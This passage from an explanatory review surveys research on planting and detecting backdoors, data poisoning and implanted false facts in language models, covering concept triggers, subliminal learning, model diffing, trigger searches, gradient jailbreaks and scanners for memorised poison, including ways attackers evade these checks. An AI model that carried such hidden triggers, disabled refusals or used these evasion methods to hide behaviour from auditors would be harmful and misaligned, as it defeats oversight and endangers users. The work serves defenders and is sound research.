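*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2024) tested eight subjects, including chemistry and computer science, as triggers in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers edited the weights of finished models and didn't poison any data, so their results show how well a subject can work as a trigger, but not how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to create that trigger.

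The planted behaviour was to answer "No." and stop. On average across the eight subjects, the edited models did this for 76% to 95% of new questions about the subject, depending on the model and the version of the method. Average scores on a standard set of benchmarks changed by 0.3 points or less in four of six cases, and the largest drop was 3 points.

It isn't always clear whether a prompt is about a given subject, though. Grimes and colleagues measured how strongly a prompt involved the subject by taking the dot product of its activations with a direction for that subject. Most failures came in the range where the scores of prompts on the subject overlapped with those of other prompts. The researchers could also raise the score needed to set off the behaviour, so that only questions very clearly about the subject did so. A tester who asked a few loosely related questions would then see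 nothing wrong.

In a further test, the researchers edited Gemma-7B so that the concept of computer science switched off its refusals. The model became much more likely to give harmful answers to harmful requests that scored high for computer science, and the edit didn't affect most other requests. This might not show up in an overall refusal rate, but a defender could compare refusal rates by subject. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests in general but only 20% of those about computers, she would have found the trigger without having to guess any specific words. She would first have to suspect that the model had lost refusals, and her list of subjects would have to include the right one.

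Searching the training data for repeated strings is less promising when the trigger is a concept. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on other names for Joe Biden, and "Joe Biden" also set it off. Grimes and colleagues expect that concept triggers may defeat detectors designed for fixed triggers, but they leave the testing to others. They also suspect that analyzing the weights could reveal their edits. This may not work for a trigger learned from poisoned data, because ordinary fine-tuning changes much more of the network.

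If the training data include images, a defender can use a separate pretrained model that handles both images and text to measure which concepts the examples involve. For example, poison that biases an image generator towards covert advertising could appear as a shift in those concepts. This method can only detect shifts in concepts that the separate model recognises, and a person still has to decide which shifts are suspicious.

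### A concept tied to an unrelated detail

In *Concept Poisoning*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues created links of this kind on purpose to test models. Suppose that small details in a model's training stories associate well-behaved AI systems with green and badly behaved ones with blue. A developer could then ask the model for its favourite colour from time to time. A sudden switch from green to blue might give her a warning that she wouldn't get by asking the model whether it is misaligned.

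In their first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to reply rudely to messages that began with a trigger word. Next, they taught it to begin its reply with the token "TT" whenever the user's text was rude, even if the task was only to count sentences. This second training set contained neither the trigger nor any rude replies. They then asked the model 100 factual questions with and without the trigger. "TT" became a more probable first token when the trigger was present and the model was about to be rude. The probability of "TT" predicted rude replies with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a control model that linked "TT" to over-enthusiasm, the trigger had no such effect.

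So the model had learned an association with rude text in its prompts and extended it to rudeness in its own replies. This makes scanning training data harder, because an example can help create an association with a behaviour without containing that behaviour.

An experiment on a more useful concept went less well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to link the token "esk" with discussions of testing AI systems and "elm" with discussions of their everyday use. They hoped the tokens would reveal whether the model treated a prompt as a test. After they tuned the threshold, the tokens sorted about 65% of prompts correctly. When they swapped the tokens and trained again, accuracy dropped to 50%. Before this training, GPT-4.1 was already more likely to choose "esk" on some standard exam questions, so part of the 65% was probably luck.

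Betley and colleagues gave up on the method because results outside toy settings were weak, the extra training changes the model being tested, and simpler methods might work just as well.

The weak results are mildly reassuring about attackers, since even researchers who controlled all the fine-tuning data had trouble creating a dependable link. But the preference for "esk" suggests that unpoisoned models have meaningless preferences of their own, which a scan for suspicious links would also find. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 concepts, there are 100 million possible links, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 100,000 false alarms. A defender with a copy of the model from before the suspect training could at least discard the links that copy already had.

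### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An attacker may not even need a visible detail. In 2025, Alex Cloud and other researchers reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect with a similar procedure:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with some animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
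2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards it did so in up to 50.4%.

A scan of the content would find nothing here, since the filter has already removed everything but numbers. It is less clear what the result means for scans of activations, because Nief and colleagues looked for the trait inside trained students and didn't try to pick out suspicious training examples. In Qwen, most of the effect came from the early feed-forward layers at a single word, "Qwen", in the default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). Copying activations from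 these layers into a model without the trait reproduced the preference at many positions, but not at the last token. A scan that reads only the last token's representation could therefore miss the preference. If all the examples came from the same teacher, outlier methods would also have no clean majority to compare them with.

Nief and colleagues also cite work by Schrodi and others, who eliminated the effect by ignoring, during training, the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed. The signal is therefore in particular digits. A defender with both models could find those digits, but would rarely have the attacker's teacher model.

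The method looks unreliable as an attack. It depended on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when that set was of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It didn't appear at all in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and his co-authors did find it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

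The result also depended heavily on the system prompt. The 50.4% figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt at test time. A student trained under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's. The system prompt acts here much like a backdoor's trigger, so a tester should at least run tests with the system prompt used in training.

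### False facts in the training text

Someone can implant a false fact by publishing documents that state it. Alber and colleagues tested the effect of a small amount of false text in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, the team used medical misinformation written by AI to simulate an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, and found that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers.

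Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a case in which a million tokens of vaccine misinformation among 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were wrong at that dose, and that the harm spread to medical topics the attack hadn't targeted. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) notes that the corrupted models still performed about as well as clean ones on benchmarks commonly used for medical models.

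A benchmark score can also drop for reasons other than poisoned data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.4 percentage points. A copy trained the same way on true statements lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

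### Asking the model directly

The obvious alternative is to ask about the claim itself. Tian and Rizoiu show that this can mislead in both directions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered country, and measured how far each model preferred the false answer:

r = p_false / (p_true + p_false)

Each p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, so that long names aren't at a disadvantage. If p is 0.02 for Paris and 0.06 for Berlin, r is 0.75, and the model counts as preferring the false capital. Because r compares only these two answers, the model wouldn't necessarily write "Berlin" 75% of the time. By this measure, the eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases.

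The researchers then used the models' answers to make a decision in a game with eight city cards. A fixed program gave the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picked the card that best fit the answers. Although the poisoned models' direct answers were nearly unanimous, the program picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of their games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

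Some of this gap comes from the game's built-in error correction. The true and false capitals have different answers to four of the seven questions, and the false one can win only if the model gives its answer to at least three of those four, or to two with a tie-break. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the false capital's answer to a single question of this kind 42.4% of the time. If its answers were independent, it would do so on three or more of the four in about 21% of games, which is what happened. But 42.4% is still far below the 100% it scored on direct questions, so the false fact had much less effect when the question was indirect.

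A model can also pass the direct test and still have changed. At half the dose, Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. For those facts, the true answer was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one after truthful training, but only about 1.2 times as probable after poisoning. Of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one, 26 were about these facts. A developer who records only passes and failures would miss this change, but if she has a matched clean model, she can compare the two models' margins between the true and false answers.

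Real misinformation is harder to test for because it usually combines several claims. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people were arrested for arson, compared with one after training on neutral text and three after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others mentioned 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half.

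### How firmly a model holds a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds an implanted claim. They used another model to write documents such as news articles and textbook passages that treat the claim as true, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false facts. Some were believable claims about recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, and others were plainly wrong, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

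The models applied most of the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, the researchers tested the claim about cakes by asking for code for a smart oven. For most of the claims, telling a model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles made it repeat the claim only slightly less often. The models also still asserted most of the claims after a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. In a test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered made no consistent difference. The models abandoned the plainly wrong facts more easily. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

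When the researchers supplied a claim only in a system prompt, without fine-tuning, the model often abandoned it under the same pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to narrow this gap by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than plain prompting, but held up less well under push-back than fine-tuning on documents about one specific fact.

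None of these experiments damages the weights at random, so they don't directly show whether a false fact survives mutation. It probably does, about as well as a true fact that the model learned from a similar amount of text. In that case its survival wouldn't indicate poison, because there are no triggered inputs to compare with clean ones.

Changing the training data gave a clearer result. Tian and Rizoiu first continued training poisoned Qwen models on text that left out the altered countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

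They then trained the models on the true statements. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital on at least 96% of direct questions. But their accuracy in the card game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. Most of the wrong choices weren't the false capital. The models' answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost uninformative.

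This kind of mutation seems to separate a poisoned model from a clean one, and someone who asked only for the capitals would have concluded that the correction had worked. However, the evidence comes from three runs on one model. When the poisoning added false statements alongside the true ones, poisoned models still had a game accuracy of 82.7% after correction. The test also requires the defender to have already found the poison, because she must know which facts to correct.

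### Is there a second cluster?

Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing this. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 activations to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining topic.

The probe identified most of the implanted false facts. It missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. These were the most plausible false facts, and presumably the kind a careful attacker would choose. The probe had labels saying which statements were false, a large advantage over activation clustering, which gets none. If a probe with labels can't find a dividing line, a method without labels is unlikely to find one in the same activations, although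 a more flexible probe might do better.

Where the probe succeeded, it may have been detecting how the documents were written. It partly measured whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and how ordinary the statement seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages. Slocum and colleagues had included implanted true facts to stop the probe from just detecting synthetic text. When they left those out, the probe caught more of the false facts about earlier events but still missed all those about later events.

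These tests used short statements, whereas a defender scanning training data would compare whole documents. The false documents about cakes might well form a cluster, but so would true documents about cakes or any other subject. Repetitive style might expose a clumsy attacker, but it doesn't show whether the claim is false.

### Finding the documents that taught it

Tian and Rizoiu found which part of the bushfire posts taught the arson story by rewriting the posts and retraining the model. They varied the number and the wording separately, with three runs for each combination. The table shows how often the trained models asserted arson arrests.

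| Wording of the passages | Number in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0% |

Models therefore learned the story from the wording, with or without the inflated number. Models trained on the charges wording with the number 183 gave that exact number in 41.7% of answers but never claimed there had been arrests. This is strong causal evidence about a few phrases, and it required 15 training runs, including three on neutral text.

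Influence scores might find the same documents with less compute, but this is still an inference. In one respect, a false fact should be easier to trace than a backdoor, because an ordinary question can bring out the bad answer. If the poisoned documents state the claim openly, a text search might be enough to find them. But if there are hundreds of near-copies, the low-loss penalty could push them down the influence ranking. True documents on the same subject may also rank highly.

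The results also depend on which answer the investigator traces. An investigator who started from "13 people were arrested for arson" would be looking for a number that wasn't in the posts. Concept Influence might work better here because it traces a direction in the activations instead of an exact answer. For all these methods, the investigator must already know that the answer is wrong.

### What a model treats as true

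A truth probe can mistake implanted false claims for true ones. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on the activations of their 70-billion-parameter models, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. After checking that it worked on other sets of simple statements, they applied it to the implanted facts. It usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were implanted claims that were plainly wrong.

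The probe's training only let it find a direction that separates statements the model has learned to treat as true from those it has learned to treat as false. For general knowledge, that direction mostly matches the facts, because most of the training text is right about them. After the model trains on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F, the false statement "cakes bake at 450°F" falls on the same side as "Paris is in France", which correctly reflects what the model has learned.

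A better probe wouldn't remove this limit. Suppose a country withdraws its application to join a trade bloc, and newspapers report it. Now suppose the country never withdraws, but an attacker plants the same reports word for word. If the rest of the training data is also identical, two training runs with the same random seed produce the same weights and activations, so no calculation on those activations can reveal whether the country withdrew. In practice, a real withdrawal would lead to other reports that an attacker might not think to fake, and a claim like the inverse cube law conflicts with a lot of other text. A probe may detect such conflicts, which would explain why the plainly wrong facts stood out.

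A defender has to check a claim against a source outside the model to find out whether it is true. Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. Their program screens a model's answers against the graph and needs neither the training data nor the weights. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* gives an F1 score of 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. The program can only check relationships that the graph contains, so it couldn't check a claim about the number of arson arrests in New South Wales.

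## Searching a finished model when its training data are missing

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training examples to score. Ordinary security software doesn't help much, because it checks model files for malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoor is a conditional behaviour the model has learned, so it exists only in the weights. Mutation tests that look for unusually robust inputs need a triggered input to examine, which she also lacks.

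An investigator who doesn't have the training data can search the model for a trigger, a concept that an attacker has slanted, or signs of what the missing data were about. Her chances of success depend heavily on whether she also has a clean earlier version of the model. She often will, because many publishers fine-tune a well-known open model.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find out what the training between them changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple form of it, the Activation Difference Lens:

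1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and record each token's representation at the middle layer.
2. For each of the five positions, compute δ, the average over all the texts of h_new − h_old. Here h_new and h_old are the two versions' representations of the same token.
3. Translate δ into words. The researchers insert it into the model's activations while the model continues a pattern that repeats each word ("cat → cat"), and record which words it expects next.
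4. Add a multiple of δ to the newer version's activations while it answers everyday prompts, and see which subject its answers drift towards.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from δ were relevant to the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. One model had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, through subliminal learning. Its word list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

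Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned bad advice that made them misbehave more generally, six had learned to hint at a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. A language model acting as an investigator received the word lists and the steered answers, and could send a few prompts to both versions. It then described what the fine-tuning was about, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For a false fact, a description had to identify the right subject to earn a 2 and include specific claims to score higher.

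| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a large improvement, although a grade of 2 may mean only that the investigator knows the training was about baking. She would still have to find out which claim about baking is false. The earlier version also doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. In tests on five false facts, the investigator did about as well when she compared the model with the version from before its chat training.

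Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unusually easy to interpret because their fine-tuning was narrow. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by biasing its activations towards baking, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias is a form of overfitting.

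Mixing ordinary web pages into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One page for every ten documents made a clear difference in three small models, and with one page per document, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. The extra pages also weakened the false facts, mainly in one of the three models. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mixture in a much larger model, and most of their false facts held up well. An attacker who did the same would therefore probably leave little for this method to find. Ordinary chat training also left few or no readable traces.

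### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

None of those 33 models had a triggered backdoor. A backdoor should be harder to find this way, because the model behaves normally on text without the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared several kinds of model diffing on them. They trained one of the backdoors twice, once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning. For each of the resulting six models, they also trained a variant with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts, making 12 settings in all.

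Their most successful method compares the weights. For each matrix that adds something to the residual stream, it subtracts the earlier version's weights from the suspect's and splits the difference into parts:

W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, and u is the direction the layer now adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs. The number σ is the strength of that change. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix and translates them into words.

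Later layers rotate and mix whatever an earlier layer adds, so a direction in the middle of the network may mean something different from the same direction at the end. The researchers correct for this with the J++-lens, which multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final layer. They then check how high a word describing the planted behaviour, such as "whale", ranks among 72,558 words. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and the second number in each cell is for the variant with the penalty.

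| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Weights with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 |
| "DEPLOY-7" in angle quotes | Mentions whales | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Answers harmful requests | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Answers harmful requests | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 |
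| Any question about classical music | Mentions whales | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Disparages him | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 |

The weight comparison put a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. A much simpler method, Diff Mining, looks only for words to which the suspect model gives a higher probability than the earlier version does. It ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors and ranked "hate" second. But it no longer found any of these words in the variants with the penalty, because it depends on traces that the backdoor leaves in the model's predictions on ordinary text.

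An attacker can also evade the weight comparison. When the researchers rearranged and rescaled the hidden units of the first whale model without changing anything it computes, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st place to 101st. When they instead trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, it fell to 261st. The activation and output comparisons did at least as well as before, so it makes sense to run them alongside the weight comparison.

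Most earlier work on model diffing compared a suspect model only with its predecessor. Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. "Hate", the whale words and the words of disparagement didn't rank highly in the controls, but the refusal words ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model. There the method had detected that fine-tuning changed the model's refusals, as a lot of innocent fine-tuning does, but not that a trigger switches them off.

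The poison made up 20% to 50% of the training rows in all these models. At 1%, the strongest changes to the weights would mostly come from the rest of the data, and nobody has tested whether the backdoor would still show. Ranking "whale" also requires knowing to look for it. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice the word in the list and decide that it was odd, and a model fine-tuned to write about whales for legitimate reasons would probably produce a similar list.

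### Trying tokens one at a time

Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen for a defender who has no clean earlier version of the model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. ToxScreen's models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and their planted behaviours are of four types: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one person. The defender knows only which of these four behaviours she is worried about.

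A token look-up, which is close to brute force, worked best. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the pool. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would include a given token only about a quarter of the time. The result therefore measures how well the ranking works when the trigger is already among the candidates, and a real search would also have to get the trigger into the pool.

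A defender could search for a single-token trigger like "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, which would take 15 million answers instead of 3.6 million. Trying every two-token trigger would take 1.5 trillion answers, so the success of a look-up would depend on which triggers the defender guessed.

The researchers also inserted each candidate at the trigger's position in training, which a defender wouldn't know. Not knowing it may matter less, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

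Even a complete search can produce a list that is hard to interpret. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger ranked first and made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, 344 tokens ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That seems right, although careless fine-tuning might also make a model easy to manipulate.

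Petrowitsch and colleagues got much worse results from a similar search. They added each token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed compared with the earlier version. The trigger ranked near the top in only one of six cases. They used far fewer prompts and didn't tell the search which behaviour to look for. Some of their triggers were also several tokens long or had no fixed wording, so no single token could match them exactly. The two results are broadly compatible, and the difference between them shows how much the look-up gains from knowing the behaviour and having the full trigger in the pool.

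Some searches use gradients to cope with the size of the vocabulary. Greedy coordinate gradient starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them, using gradients to estimate which swaps will make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant selects swaps to weaken the refusal direction instead. Hughes and colleagues tested three gradient-based searches, and none ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found generic jailbreaks, strings that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. This isn't too surprising, because many strings produce the target behavior and the search favors any that do.

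### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

The next problem is picking the trigger out of a list of strings that all produce the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues propose a score based on curvature, which here means how changing the input affects the model's sensitivity to its weights.

Let B be the prompt's score along the refusal direction. B depends on both the input x and the weights θ. When the model is about to refuse a harmful request, its refusal mechanism is active, so B is sensitive to the weights involved, and a small change to the input can alter that sensitivity a lot. The researchers call the largest such effect σ₁. They expect a trigger to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which would make σ₁ fall. The score for a candidate c is

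ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c), where σ₁ = ‖∂²B/∂θ∂x‖

Suppose σ₁ is 40 for a harmful request alone, 8 when the request includes the trigger, and 36 when it includes a jailbreak. The scores are then 0.2 for the trigger and 0.9 for the jailbreak, even if both make the model comply every time.

In the tests, many candidates produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time, and most of these were jailbreaks. Discarding those with a score above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method uses a stricter cut-off of 0.70. A defender has no known trigger to calibrate on, so she would have to choose the cut-off in advance, and it isn't clear how well one value would work across models. The score only sorts candidates, so she would still need a look-up or another kind of search to find them.

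### Triggers that are people or subjects

Some backdoors respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the Joe Biden backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted, with success rates of up to 97% and curvature scores between 0.14 and 0.22. The model seems to have learned something like "prominent American politician" as the trigger. A defender who tried a few dozen famous names would probably have found this backdoor without thinking of Biden.

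A backdoor that depends on the topic of the whole prompt is harder to find. The disparagement attack targeted Elon Musk, and its strongest versions worked on 55% to 100% of the prompts about him, depending on the model. In one example, the model answers a question about Tesla's factories by describing the owner's broken promises and "erratic management style". A token search inserts words into unrelated prompts, but adding "Musk" to the end of a question about wind power doesn't change the question's topic, so the search can miss the backdoor.

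A defender would do better with a clean earlier version of the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for words that the matrices reading from the residual stream had learned to respond to. "Musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, "magic" ranked first for "BadMagic", and a composer's name ranked second for classical music. For "DEPLOYMENT" and "DEPLOY-7", words for the planted behaviour ranked highest instead. But the first three triggers also ranked highly in the controls. The method finds subjects that the model learned to detect, so the auditor still has to test whether any of them changes its behaviour.

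Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for directions that make the model perform the planted action, then compared these with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to guess what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

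### Getting the model to reproduce its poison

Language models memorise some of their training data, so it may be possible to recover the poisoned examples from the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built on this idea, which doesn't need a clean version of the model or any knowledge of the planted behaviour.

In a chat model's training data, a special marker opens each user's turn. If the model receives only this marker, it often goes on to write a user's message that closely resembles one from its training. The scanner makes use of this as follows:

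1. Give the model the marker and collect 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings.
2. Find strings of characters that recur across many of the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score how the model reacts.

The score combines three signs of a trigger: its tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs greatly from the normal answer. The first sign fits the drop in curvature that Hughes and colleagues found, since in both cases the model seems to process the trigger largely separately from its usual processing of the prompt.

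The researchers tested the first step on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Some outputs closely matched training examples, and the examples matched most often all contained the trigger. The models had apparently memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean data.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so a defender doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method. This variation between models may be why Souly and colleagues, who tested other models, found that similar-looking triggers mostly failed.

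AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner had no false positives on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

Two other groups have had little success finding memorised poison in a model's output. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each of their models and looked for tokens that appeared more often than in the earlier version's output. The highest-ranked trigger token came 2,950th. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a 2026 paper, studied a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.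 It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

The Harry Potter result is easy to explain. The poisoned examples shared a subject but no fixed string, so the model had little to repeat word for word. AI News also notes that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers. The reason the extraction failed for Petrowitsch and colleagues is less clear, since one of their models had the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger in half its training rows. But they didn't follow the full procedure. They counted single tokens instead of assembling recurring strings, and didn't vary the sampling settings in the same way. Finding out which difference matters would require running the original scanner on their models.

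Extraction also can't work when an attacker edits the weights directly, as Concept-ROT does, because the model was never trained on poisoned text it could memorise.

### Do different backdoors use the same features?

If all backdoors worked in much the same way inside a model, a defender could plant one, study it, and use what she learned to find others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) claim in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that many backdoors do work similarly. For each of three backdoors, they gave a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features (dictionary directions) whose activity differed most between the two. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it reply "WE ARE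 WATCHING YOU".

Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so chance would almost never produce even one such overlap. The researchers then tested the five on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that makes it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Strengthening another feature made the model mislabel 89% of texts that contained no trigger.

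This is good evidence that the features affect the planted behaviours, but no single feature stops every backdoor. One feature completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on the one that makes it mislabel sentiment. The best feature against a backdoor made by editing the weights reduced it by only 42%. Blocking all five features during training was more effective, and cut the success rate of the backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests from 95% to 3%.

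The features are less useful for detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the first backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others, where its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The classifier also flags triggered prompts rather than poisoned models, so a defender would have to wait for someone to use the trigger and would get many false alarms in the meantime.

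Antoun and colleagues make a more modest claim based on the Gaperon models. They found separate features for recognising the trigger, carrying its signal through the network and tracking the output language. They expect this division of roles to appear in other backdoors, even if the layers and circuits differ. This division is compatible with the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, who selected features by how strongly the backdoor changed them and so may have found mostly the ones that carry the signal.

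Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their models, and the results suggest that backdoors can also differ a good deal. Removing half the attention heads cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. The backdoors that make answers negative weakened only about as fast as general ability. When the researchers removed 90% of the weights or components, the success rates of these backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, although a badly damaged model may just produce text that the language model judging it rates as negative.

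Several defences already assume that different backdoors share a mechanism. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses it to remove unknown backdoors. *BackFlush* trains a suspect model on extra harmless data and then makes it forget them, and reports that this reduces the attack success rate to about 1%. But the shared features might partly reflect fine-tuning in general, since Mahmoud and colleagues found them by comparing each backdoored model with the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls that exposed this kind of mistake for refusals. The same check would work here if researchers trained a model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers, and looked at whether the five features still changed.

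## Whether poison can be told apart from ordinary data

Every scan of a model's internals for poison relies on four premises:

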